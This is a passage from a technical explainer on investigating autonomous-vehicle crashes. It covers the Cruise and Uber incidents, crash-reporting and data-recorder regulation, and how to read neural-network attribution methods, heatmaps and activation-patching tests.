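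The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its inquiry with the *ODI Resume* (2025). According to this document, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles in November 2023 and said that a car running the updated version would have stayed still in this event. The recall dealt with what the car did after a collision. Speeding up towards a pedestrian and ignoring a likely collision in the next lane are separate problems.

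Cruise then had trouble finding out what had happened and telling others. The remote staff, contractors in Arizona, had seen the woman on the front of the car and heard the bumps as it moved. Within three minutes the car had sent them a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. Employees in San Francisco at first recorded a minor collision, and more than six hours passed before their crisis team looked at the remote centre's data and established that the car had dragged her.

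More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met its regulators that day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings but did not mention the dragging aloud. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise also left the dragging out of two written reports to NHTSA. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive anyone, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

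### Looking for causes outside the networks

An investigation of only the networks would miss most of what went wrong in Tempe and much of what went wrong in San Francisco. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the Therac-25 study, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) for wider investigations. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a process under control. Investigators diagram who or what controls each part of the system, from the software that works the brakes up to the managers and regulators. For each controller, they ask what it was supposed to prevent, what it did, what information it had, and why its action seemed right at the time. At Cruise, the software treated a frontal impact as a side impact, the crisis team was working from a report of a minor collision, and officials had an incomplete account. All three acted on wrong descriptions that better information could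 have corrected, but changing the collision software would correct only the first. The method doesn't measure how much each cause contributed, and its results depend on what the investigators include in the diagram.

### What companies must record, report and disclose

Federal reporting in the United States currently follows NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028. The companies it names must report a crash on a public road if their automated driving system was on at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. They have five days from learning of the crash if someone died or went to hospital, if any vehicle struck a pedestrian or cyclist, if an air bag went off, or if a vehicle needed towing. They report less serious crashes with property damage monthly. Companies can be fined up to $27,874 per violation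 per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports.

Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the agency often took several days to follow up anyway, and that most companies contact it directly after a noteworthy crash. Such contact is only partly reassuring, because Cruise contacted NHTSA the day after its crash but failed to mention the dragging.

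The order covers crashes, so companies need not report a car that drives into a closed construction zone without hitting anything, although NHTSA can still investigate. It also requires companies to report what they know, but does not specify what their cars must record. Federal rules may eventually go further. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave. California law already requires autonomous vehicles to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision.

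How far back a recording should go is disputed. SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021) recommended five seconds, saying there was no evidence that a longer recording would change the outcome of any crash analysis. In the Tempe crash, a five-second recording would have missed only the first two detections. In the San Francisco crash, however, it would have started just after the woman left the Cruise car's lane, and would not have shown that the car had been speeding up towards her. SAE wrote its recommendation before companies were deploying automated driving systems commercially, and said the recommendation might change.

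The first worldwide rules for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum adopted on 24 June 2026, will require cars to record safety-relevant data. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026), but an official of the responsible working party gave January 2027 in an AFP report published by CTV News. The rules exist in two versions because countries belong to two treaties. Members of the 1958 agreement, including the European Union, Japan and Britain, recognise one another's approvals. The United States and China voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement that has no mutual recognition, and American companies will not have to follow them unless the United States writes them into its law.

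The DSSAD, a recorder for automated cars, stores two kinds of data, according to a summary of the *DSSAD guidance document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. It logs when events happen, such as the system switching on or off or the car leaving its operating limits. After a trigger such as a collision, it also saves continuous data on the car's movement and sensors. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group on recorders agreed to make camera images mandatory, but experts were still amending the recording requirements shortly before the vote, so the adopted rule may differ. TRL, a British transport research company, says the record can show whether the system or a person was in control, and therefore who is legally liable. Explaining why the system made a decision will probably still require the developer's own logs and weights.

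Industry groups object to parts of the scheme. CLEPA, the association of European car parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that storing more data than necessary would raise costs and complicate the vehicles. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), OICA and CLEPA argue that, for lorries and buses, sudden deceleration is too sensitive a trigger to be useful over several months. That objection has some force, because a recorder with limited space could fill up with hard stops and overwrite the event an investigator needs.

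In its non-binding 2024 guidance on machine learning in aviation, EASA separates what pilots and other users need to understand during operation from what engineers and investigators need afterwards. For the second group, it asks applicants to record the operational data needed to explain how the system behaved and interacted with its users, and to provide a way to retrieve that data. Conventional flight data recorders on large airliners keep at least the last 25 hours of data, far more than any of the car recorders described here, but they were not designed to capture what happens inside a neural network.

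The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. After a serious incident, the provider must tell the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if it may have caused a death. The provider may not alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

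These duties will apply to fewer systems in this field than one might expect. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own safety laws, so it does not directly require a robotaxi to keep such logs. As adopted in 2024, it does cover many medical devices, including software that sorts head scans. But if that software missed a bleed and a patient was harmed, the manufacturer would generally report it under the EU's medical device rules instead, which have similar deadlines.

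The EU's new product liability directive gives injured people more help. It treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant who shows that their case is plausible may ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the injury, if the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may then try to prove the opposite. The rule on technical complexity could matter a great deal for neural networks, because even full access to the weights might not let a claimant show why a car failed to brake.

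### When one network does the whole job

The Tempe timeline was possible because Uber's software produced labels and predicted paths that people could read. Some driving systems don't produce these intermediate outputs. In 2016, engineers at Nvidia described a network that turned the pixels from a single front camera directly into steering commands. People call this end-to-end driving, whereas a modular system has separate parts that pass defined information to one another.

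Suppose a car driven by an end-to-end neural network hits a pedestrian. The investigator has the camera images, the steering and braking commands, and the millions of numbers the network computed in between. The network may have failed to detect the pedestrian. It may have detected her but predicted that she would stop, or predicted her path correctly and still chosen a bad path for the car. The commands could be the same in all three cases, but the repairs would differ. Engineers might need more training images of people at night in the first case, more examples of people crossing in the second, or a heavier training penalty for passing too close in the third.

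Dividing a system into modules makes its intermediate stages readable but discards information between them. When Uber's perception software labelled the woman "other", the prediction software received nothing useful about her direction. A single network trained on the whole task might have learned to use her movement regardless of what she looked like. The narrow connection between the two modules helped cause the failure but also made it easier to find.

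Developers try to keep both advantages by adding intermediate outputs to a large network. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that tracks objects, maps the road, predicts how other road users will move and plans a path. Its designers trained these parts together to serve the final plan, but engineers can still inspect each output after a failure, as they would in a modular system. Some newer driving models also write out reasons for their decisions.

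An added output does not necessarily show what the planner used. Suppose the shared part of a network produces two numbers, p and q. The pedestrian output depends on p, while the planned path depends only on q. Detecting a pedestrian then has no effect on the plan, so a pedestrian score of 0.9 in a crash log does not show that the planner used the detection badly. Better planning examples might not help until training connects the detection to the plan. An investigator can test for this connection by changing p, leaving q alone, and running the planner again to see whether the path changes.

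## Finding which parts of the input mattered

Once investigators have traced a failure to a network, such as a detector that missed a pedestrian, they want to know what in the picture led to its answer. Attribution methods give each part of the input a number, called an attribution, for how much it contributed to one output. For pictures, software usually shows these numbers as a heatmap of colours laid over the photograph. Heatmaps are quick to make but easy to misread, because different methods measure different things yet produce similar-looking results.

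### Gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The invented one-unit detector computes 2 × contrast + 1 × height − 1, so its gradient is 2 for contrast and 1 for height. An extra 0.01 of contrast would add 0.02 to the score. Backpropagation can calculate the gradient for every pixel in one pass, so this method takes very little compute. It is useful when an engineer wants to know which small change to the input would change the output most.

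Gradients are reliable only close to the original picture. In the two-unit detector, the gradient for contrast is −2 at the pedestrian's contrast of 0.2, which does not indicate that the car would have braked at contrast 0.4.

The gradient can also be zero, or close to it, for an input that mattered a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, although the output depends entirely on that input. The same can happen with a detector that is already certain of its answer.

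### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

To get round this problem, Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients. An engineer chooses a baseline, which is a reference input to compare the real one with. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages each gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by how far that input moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

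Here F is the network's output, x is the real input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. Software approximates the integral by averaging over 20 to 300 points. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

The one-unit detector's gradients are constant, so the calculation is short. The pedestrian in the dark coat has contrast 0.2 and height 0.5, and her score is −0.1. With a baseline of zero for both inputs, the attribution is 0.2 × 2 = +0.4 for contrast and 0.5 × 1 = +0.5 for height. These add up to 0.9, the difference between her score and the baseline's score of −1. With a typical scene as the baseline, with contrast 0.5 and height 0.5, the attribution is (0.2 − 0.5) × 2 = −0.6 for contrast and 0 for height. These add up to −0.6, the difference between her score and the typical scene's score of 0.5.

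Both calculations use the same network and picture, but only the second attributes her low score to low contrast. Compared with the all-zero baseline, both of her features raised the score. The typical scene shows why she scored lower than most pedestrians, which is closer to what an investigator wants to know. To find out why the car treated her like a plastic bag, an investigator could use the bag from the training example as the baseline, with contrast 0.3 and height 0.3. Contrast would then get −0.2 and height +0.2, because her extra height exactly made up for her lower contrast. All three answers are correct, but each baseline answers a different question.

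With the two-unit detector, contrast gets an attribution of −0.4 against both the all-zero baseline and the typical scene, but for opposite reasons. Her coat stood out too much compared with zero contrast and too little compared with the typical scene. Readers of a report can't tell which reason applies unless the report gives the baseline along with the attribution.

For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues suggested an entirely black image as the baseline. This is a poor choice for investigating why a car failed to detect someone in black clothing at night. A black pixel has the same value in the baseline and the photograph, so the formula gives it a score of exactly zero, regardless of how the network used it.

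### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis of SHAP, one of the most widely used attribution methods. The calculation starts with every input missing, adds the inputs one at a time and notes how much each addition changes the output. It then averages those changes over every possible order:

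φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, n is the number of inputs, and f(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present.

If zero stands for a missing input, the two-unit detector from earlier scores −0.2 with both inputs missing. Adding contrast first leaves the score unchanged, and then adding height raises it by 0.1. In the other order, adding height raises the score by 0.5, and then adding contrast lowers it by 0.4. Averaged over the two orders, contrast contributes −0.2 to the score and height contributes +0.3.

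Integrated gradients gives −0.4 and +0.5 for the same network, picture and baseline. Both pairs add up to 0.1, and both are calculated correctly. The effect of contrast in this detector depends on height, and the two methods divide that joint effect differently. Sundararajan and colleagues discussed a similar case and thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other.

SHAP usually fills in missing inputs with values from other examples, so its baseline is an average over many scenes. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, each input's score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. SHAP would therefore again give −0.6 and 0 for the one-unit detector if the average scene had contrast 0.5 and height 0.5.

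Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only attributions of their type with three properties: they add up to the output, they give nothing to a missing input, and an input's share never falls when the network changes so that the input contributes more. These are sensible rules for dividing up a score, but they don't guarantee that the shares predict what would happen if the scene changed. Exact calculation is also impossible for photographs, because even a 100 × 100 picture has 10,000 pixels, which can be added in far too many orders to try them all. Software instead samples some of the orders or treats blocks of pixels as single inputs.

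### Fitting a simple model near one picture

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, builds a simple imitation of the network around one picture. The software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them and runs the network on each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the output from which patches are visible, using only a few patches. Copies closer to the original count for more. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises

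Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the network's output for the altered copy z, and π(z) is larger for copies nearer the original. The weights in g are the attributions. LIME needs no access to the network's weights, which helps an outside investigator who can run the software but not inspect it.

The result depends on which inputs count as near. For two-unit pedestrians of height 0.5, a line fitted to contrasts between 0.15 and 0.25 has a slope of −2. A line fitted with equal weight to the four pedestrians in the earlier table, with contrasts from 0.1 to 0.4, is flat. This suggests that contrast doesn't matter, although it was the only difference between the pedestrians the car braked for and those it didn't. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised that a very uneven network might have no faithful simple imitation, and proposed measuring how well the imitation fits. That measurement would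 reveal the problem here, because the flat line wrongly predicts a score of 0 for all four pedestrians.

### Checking that the heatmap depends on the network

A heatmap that outlines a pedestrian can look convincing even if it reveals nothing about the network, because software could draw the outline without using the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that stays the same cannot depend on that learning.

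Heatmaps from plain gradients changed when layers of the network were randomized, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions rather than single pixels. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, produced almost the same heatmaps however many layers were random. Its heatmaps also looked much like the output of an ordinary edge detector, which needs no training.

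With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers were randomized, and ranking the attributions by size gave a similar order to before. But when their signs were included, the correlation with the original fell to zero almost immediately. People who look only at a heatmap's brightness could therefore mistake a random network's heatmap for a trained one's.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until the networks had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as positive evidence, even though the labels had nothing to do with the digits.

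*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defended some of the methods that had failed the randomisation tests. It used pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and both gave visibly different heatmaps for a random network. The original failures may therefore have depended partly on the pictures, because when one object fills the frame there is little else to highlight. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) later applied the tests to object detectors, the kind of network that finds pedestrians. Passing the tests shows that a heatmap depends on the network's weights, but not that it ranks the parts of the picture correctly.

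### Questions that attributions cannot settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients, SHAP and similar methods can do no better than guessing at questions such as whether a slightly lighter coat would have raised the score. The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is linear if, whenever a network adds up a separate function of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

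The theorem also requires the baseline to include values outside the range the question is about, as a black image or a whole training set nearly always does. The type of network must be flexible enough to behave differently near the picture than further from it, which is true of most networks in practical use.

Two detectors with the same attribution show why the result holds. With the typical scene as the baseline, the two-unit detector attributes −0.4 to contrast. So does a second detector whose score, at height 0.5, rises steadily from −0.1 at contrast 0.2 to 0.3 at contrast 0.5. A slightly lighter coat would lower the two-unit detector's score and raise the second detector's, so nobody could tell from the −0.4 which would happen. The attribution depends on how the detector behaves all the way from the baseline to the picture, so it can fail to show how the score responds to small changes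 in the picture.

Someone using the attribution is correct if they report a rise when there is one or a fall when there is one. Under the theorem's conditions, the worst-case chances of being correct in these two cases can't add up to more than 1. Tossing a coin already reaches that total, with a 0.5 chance in each case.

This is a worst case over every network of a given type, and the methods might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They took 20 test examples and changed one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On the tabular data, plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close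 to guessing. However, the image tests scored individual pixels, while an investigator usually cares about whole objects, such as a coat or a wheel, so the results don't rule out that a heatmap can point to the right region.

The theorem does not rule out simpler methods. For a small enough change, the plain gradient shows whether the output is sensitive to an input. For larger changes, an engineer can try many values and run the network each time. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many runs it would take to find out whether changing ten pixels by 5% could move the output by more than 1%, assuming a limit on how fast the output can change. About 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of such cases with no false alarms. By the same formula, a single feature needs only about five runs, so narrowing the question first can save many runs.

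*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of changing those features directly. The attributions correlated modestly with the size of the effects, at 0.26 to 0.28, but had no detectable relation to their direction. If image detectors behave similarly, a heatmap would be better at showing which parts of an image affected a detection than whether they helped or hurt it.

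*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose a pedestrian's head and shoulders nearly always appear together. One training run may produce a network that relies on the head, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on the shoulders. A faithful ranking must place the head higher for the first network and the shoulders higher for the second. A stable ranking must keep the same order for both, and a complete ranking cannot treat the two features as tied. An investigator can give up stability, because the investigation only needs to explain the network that was in the car. Losing stability is a bigger problem for engineers who compare heatmaps from before and after retraining, since the marked region may move for reasons unrelated to the repair.

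### When methods disagree

Disagreement between methods was already a familiar problem in 2022. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree about the same prediction. The interviewees cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement across several kinds of model. They also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

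Newer results show that the amount of disagreement depends on what is compared. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features for a credit-risk model, but LIME's top feature ranked eleventh in SHAP's list. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's across repeated runs, because LIME uses random samples. Replacing exact ages with age bands changed SHAP's results more than LIME's, although part of that difference may come from how the two methods define their attributions.

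Explanation methods can also agree closely. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), two related methods ranked the channels of a medical recording almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93. This is reassuring about the calculations, but related methods can share the same weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods.

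Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, for example, gave different correct answers for the two-unit detector. Measuring faithfulness may not settle which explanation is better, because *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One common measure, sufficiency, is how far the output falls when only the marked parts remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how far it falls when the marked parts are removed, so higher is better.

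Suppose a detector gives a fully visible pedestrian a score of 1.0. The score is 0.5 if only her head is visible and 0.3 if only her torso is. It is 0.9 if her head is hidden and 0.6 if her torso is hidden. The head is the better explanation by sufficiency, because showing only the head lowers the score by 0.5, compared with 0.7 for the torso. But hiding the torso lowers the score by 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the head, so the torso is the better explanation by comprehensiveness. An investigator has to decide whether to ask which part was enough for the output or which part was necessary for it.

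### The dispute over retraining

Many researchers test attributions by deleting the pixels ranked most important and measuring how far the network's accuracy falls. But an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data, and accuracy may fall for that reason alone. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which deletes the top-ranked pixels throughout the dataset and trains a new network on what is left. If the deleted pixels were important, the new network should do badly. By this test, many popular attribution methods were no better than choosing pixels at random.

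Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, argue that the test is partly at fault. ROAR deletes pixels with high positive attributions and leaves those with negative ones, which may still carry information. For example, part of a handwritten 7 looks like a 1, so a network may count those pixels as evidence against 7. When ROAR deletes the rest of the digit, a "1" remains, and the retrained network can learn that this shape means 7.

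Their alternative keeps the pixels with the highest attributions and deletes the rest. This table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks, in per cent, after 90% of the pixels had gone:

| Dataset | Random pixels deleted | Highest integrated gradients deleted | Lowest integrated gradients deleted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 78.6 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 63.3 | 79.5 | 83.9 |
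| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 60.2 | 60.7 | 72.0 |

A good method should score below random deletion in the middle column and above it in the last column. Integrated gradients always meets the second criterion but never the first. It also beat plain gradients and SmoothGrad on all three datasets when Cai and colleagues kept the highest values, whereas ROAR's rankings varied between datasets.

Their case is persuasive about ROAR's weakness but less so about the replacement. They favour it partly because it ranks the methods as theory predicts, but such a test should also check the theory. Both versions may also leak information about the answer. The attributions determine which pixels are deleted, so the shape of the deleted area can itself reveal the answer to a retrained network. That could help explain why accuracy on the digits stayed at 97% or more whichever end of the ranking the researchers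 deleted from.

The new tests only partly supported integrated gradients. Cai and colleagues also tried a version that needs less computation because it retrains only the network's final layer. In that version, integrated gradients performed about as well as random deletion on SwinT, a large image network with a different design, though adding noise to the calculation restored much of the method's performance. A method that works on one network may therefore fail on another, so an investigator would need to test it on the network involved in the failure.

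Researchers still disagree about how reliable ROAR is. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that ROAR and most tests without retraining rank methods differently depending on whether they delete the most or the least relevant pixels first. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls ROAR "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria", because retraining deals with the problem of unfamiliar pictures. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses ROAR to promote a new variant of integrated gradients. Deleting half the pixels in CIFAR-10 images by that variant's ranking and retraining the network reduced its accuracy to about 30%.

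A more basic drawback for accident work is that retraining produces a different network, which may use information that the original didn't. ROAR can help researchers choose between methods, but it can't show that a particular heatmap correctly explains what the network in the car did.

### Can people find a hidden false cue?

Sometimes a network learns a false cue, which accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. In the best-known demonstration that explanations can expose such a cue, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including one that labeled a husky on snow as a wolf. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After the students saw LIME's explanations,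 only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures again without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. Snow is also easy to see and name, so explanations may be less effective at exposing subtler cues.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set a harder test. They planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures for one class, then confirmed that the resulting networks relied on it. In a study with 200 people, they asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible false cues. These are the median ratings for networks that relied on one:

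| What participants saw | No warning | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but only the group using TCAV clearly rejected the flawed network, and only when given a warning. TCAV measures how much a chosen concept matters to a network's prediction of a class, so someone must think of the concept first.

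The heatmaps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not use it. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely heatmaps matched the tag, on a scale where unrelated pictures score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For hand X-rays, the scores were 0.65 to 0.81 in networks that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 in networks that did not. For dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag slightly better in the network that did not use it than in the one that did. Heatmaps may highlight high-contrast lettering whether or not the network uses it.

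*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general conclusion and argued that some explanation methods may reveal false cues nobody knew about. It compares explanations from networks trained with and without a false cue. Researchers can train both kinds, but an accident investigator usually has only the network that failed.

A network may also fail because a false cue it relies on is missing from the picture. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by a red patch that researchers had added to the training pictures. It then mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. Grad-CAM could not mark the patch because it was not in that picture. The researchers found the patch by tracing the decision back to the most influential training pictures and the regions that mattered in them.

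Grad-CAM did better than plain gradients in a test in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, where a network had learned that a white square in the corner meant "automobile". On pictures with the square, the brightest point fell on it every time with Grad-CAM and 96% of the time with plain gradients. On pictures without the square, the brightest point still fell on the empty corner 92% of the time with Grad-CAM and 56% with plain gradients. The square's fixed position probably helped. An investigator who saw an empty corner highlighted would still have to guess what the network had learned to detect there.

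Looking for patterns across many explanations may work better than studying one. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes software that searches a classifier's explanations for recurring sounds. The software clearly identified three of the four false cues the classifiers had learned, described the fourth too vaguely, and raised no false alarms. Engineers can group heatmaps from many pictures similarly, but an investigator may have only one crash to work from.

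### Reading a heatmap after a failure

Suppose a detector misses a person pushing a bicycle, and a heatmap highlights the front wheel. The investigator should first check which output the heatmap explains. If the detector's output was "empty road", a heatmap for that output may mostly highlight asphalt, but the investigator needs one for the low pedestrian score. The record should also include the method, the baseline and the signs of the attributions, so that someone else can repeat the calculation and know what it compared.

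With integrated gradients, the investigator may then conclude that the wheel accounts for a certain part of the difference between this picture's score and the baseline's. The wheel is therefore reasonable to test next, particularly if randomizing the weights changes the heatmap and the wheel stays marked under other sensible baselines. Adebayo and colleagues advise investigators who already suspect a visible cue to use pictures that contain it and to explain the output they think it favours.

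The investigator cannot conclude from the bright patch on the wheel that the car would have braked for the same person without the bicycle, or that the network recognised a wheel. The network may have responded to a bright curve or to the way the wheel hid the person's legs. Unmarked areas of the heatmap may have mattered too, especially dark clothing if the method uses a black image as its baseline. If engineers retrain the detector and the bright patch moves from the wheel to the person, they still have to test whether the new detector finds people with bicycles.

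Most of these doubts are quick to investigate. Covering the wheel and running the detector again takes a fraction of a second and gives direct evidence of whether the wheel mattered, provided the edited picture still looks like something the camera could have recorded.

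## Reading the network's internals and its stated reasons

Covering the front wheel can show that the wheel affected the detector's answer, but not what the network computed in between. Anyone with the weights can inspect those intermediate values. Some newer driving models also write out a reason for their planned path, which anyone can read. Both the values and the written reasons can suggest a false explanation, so researchers test them in much the same way, by changing the value or the sentence, rerunning the rest of the model and checking whether the output changes.

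### Finding a concept and testing it

Researchers often call a unit a neuron, and the number it produces its activation. To find out what a neuron stands for, they run many pictures through the network and look at the ones that produce its highest activations. If nearly all of these pictures contain bicycles, they label it a bicycle neuron.

A network may instead spread a concept over several neurons. Suppose a car raises one neuron by 3, a pedestrian raises another by 3, and a bicycle raises both by 3. Neither neuron alone identifies bicycles, but their sum is 6 for a bicycle and 3 for a car or a pedestrian alone. Researchers call a weighted combination like this a direction. Directions can be ambiguous too, because a car and a pedestrian in the same picture also give 6.

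A label based on a neuron's activations shows only a correlation, and the neuron may have no effect on the braking decision. Activation patching tests whether it does. An engineer saves the neuron's activation from one run, inserts it into a run on a different picture, and lets the network finish its calculation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) defines the effect as the output with the replaced value minus the output without it.

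The two-unit detector from earlier illustrates the procedure. The pedestrian with contrast 0.2, whom the car misses, gives A = 0, B = 0.1 and a score of −0.1. The pedestrian with contrast 0.4 gives A = 0.3, B = 0 and a score of 0.1, so the car brakes. If an engineer reruns the missed pedestrian with A set to 0.3, its value for the second pedestrian, the score becomes 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the car brakes. The effect is 0.2 − (−0.1) = 0.3. Setting only B to its value for the second pedestrian, 0, lowers the score to −0.2. Unit A therefore seems responsible for the miss.

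Using the pedestrian of contrast 0.1 as the comparison reverses the result. That pedestrian gives A = 0 and B = 0.3, so replacing A changes nothing, while replacing B raises the score to 0.1 and makes the car brake. The choice of comparison matters as much as the choice of baseline in integrated gradients. Replacement can also put a network into a state that no similar picture would produce. At height 0.5, A and B are never both above zero, but the first replacement made them 0.3 and 0.1.

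Engineers can replace larger parts in the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the test on an image network that classifies spectrograms, which are pictures of sounds. The test inserts the output of a whole block of neurons from one recording into the network's run on another, then checks whether the answer changes to "vacuum cleaner". Each replacement needs its own run, so for large networks researchers often use gradients to estimate the effects first.

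### A replacement test on a driving network

*Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) applies this test to GTRS, a network that scores many possible paths for a car. GTRS has separate outputs for qualities such as avoiding collisions, obeying traffic lights and making progress. The paper examines the list of numbers that the network computes for each path just before scoring it.

Motzkus and Bernhard first trained a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns a dictionary of directions and rewrites each list of numbers as a sum of only a few dictionary entries. One version had 256 entries and used at most 64 at a time. To label the entries, they looked at the scenes that activated each one most and grouped entries that tended to be active together. One group responded to a car ahead.

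They then measured how much each entry affected each output. A gradient estimate gave them a shortlist. For every entry on it, they replaced the entry's value with its average over the dataset and computed the outputs again:

effect = average of |output with the real value − output with the average value|

In an example with invented numbers, the "car ahead" entry has a value of 2.4 in one scene, and the network gives the chosen path a traffic-light score of 0.90. Replacing 2.4 with the entry's average over the dataset, 0.3, lowers the score to 0.72, so the effect in this scene is 0.18. If two other scenes give effects of 0.10 and 0.08, the average effect is 0.12. For the "car ahead" group, Motzkus and Bernhard used the ten scenes that activated each entry most.

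Motzkus and Bernhard found that entry 58, one of the "car ahead" entries, influenced the traffic-light score. They suggest that the network learned to use a close car in front as a clue because it often means a junction or a red light. If they are right, the network might judge traffic lights less well on an empty road, which engineers could test. More reassuringly, when they examined paths likely to hit the car in front, the same group of entries had a much stronger influence on the collision scores.

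An active entry doesn't always favour the path the car chooses. In one scene, an entry for yellow markings at left turns was highly active although the car's chosen path went straight, and the entry lowered that path's score. Someone who looked only at activations might have concluded that the car was preparing to turn. Examining activations can also reveal inputs that a network doesn't use. Removing the rear camera from iPad, a second driving network, left the activations unchanged.

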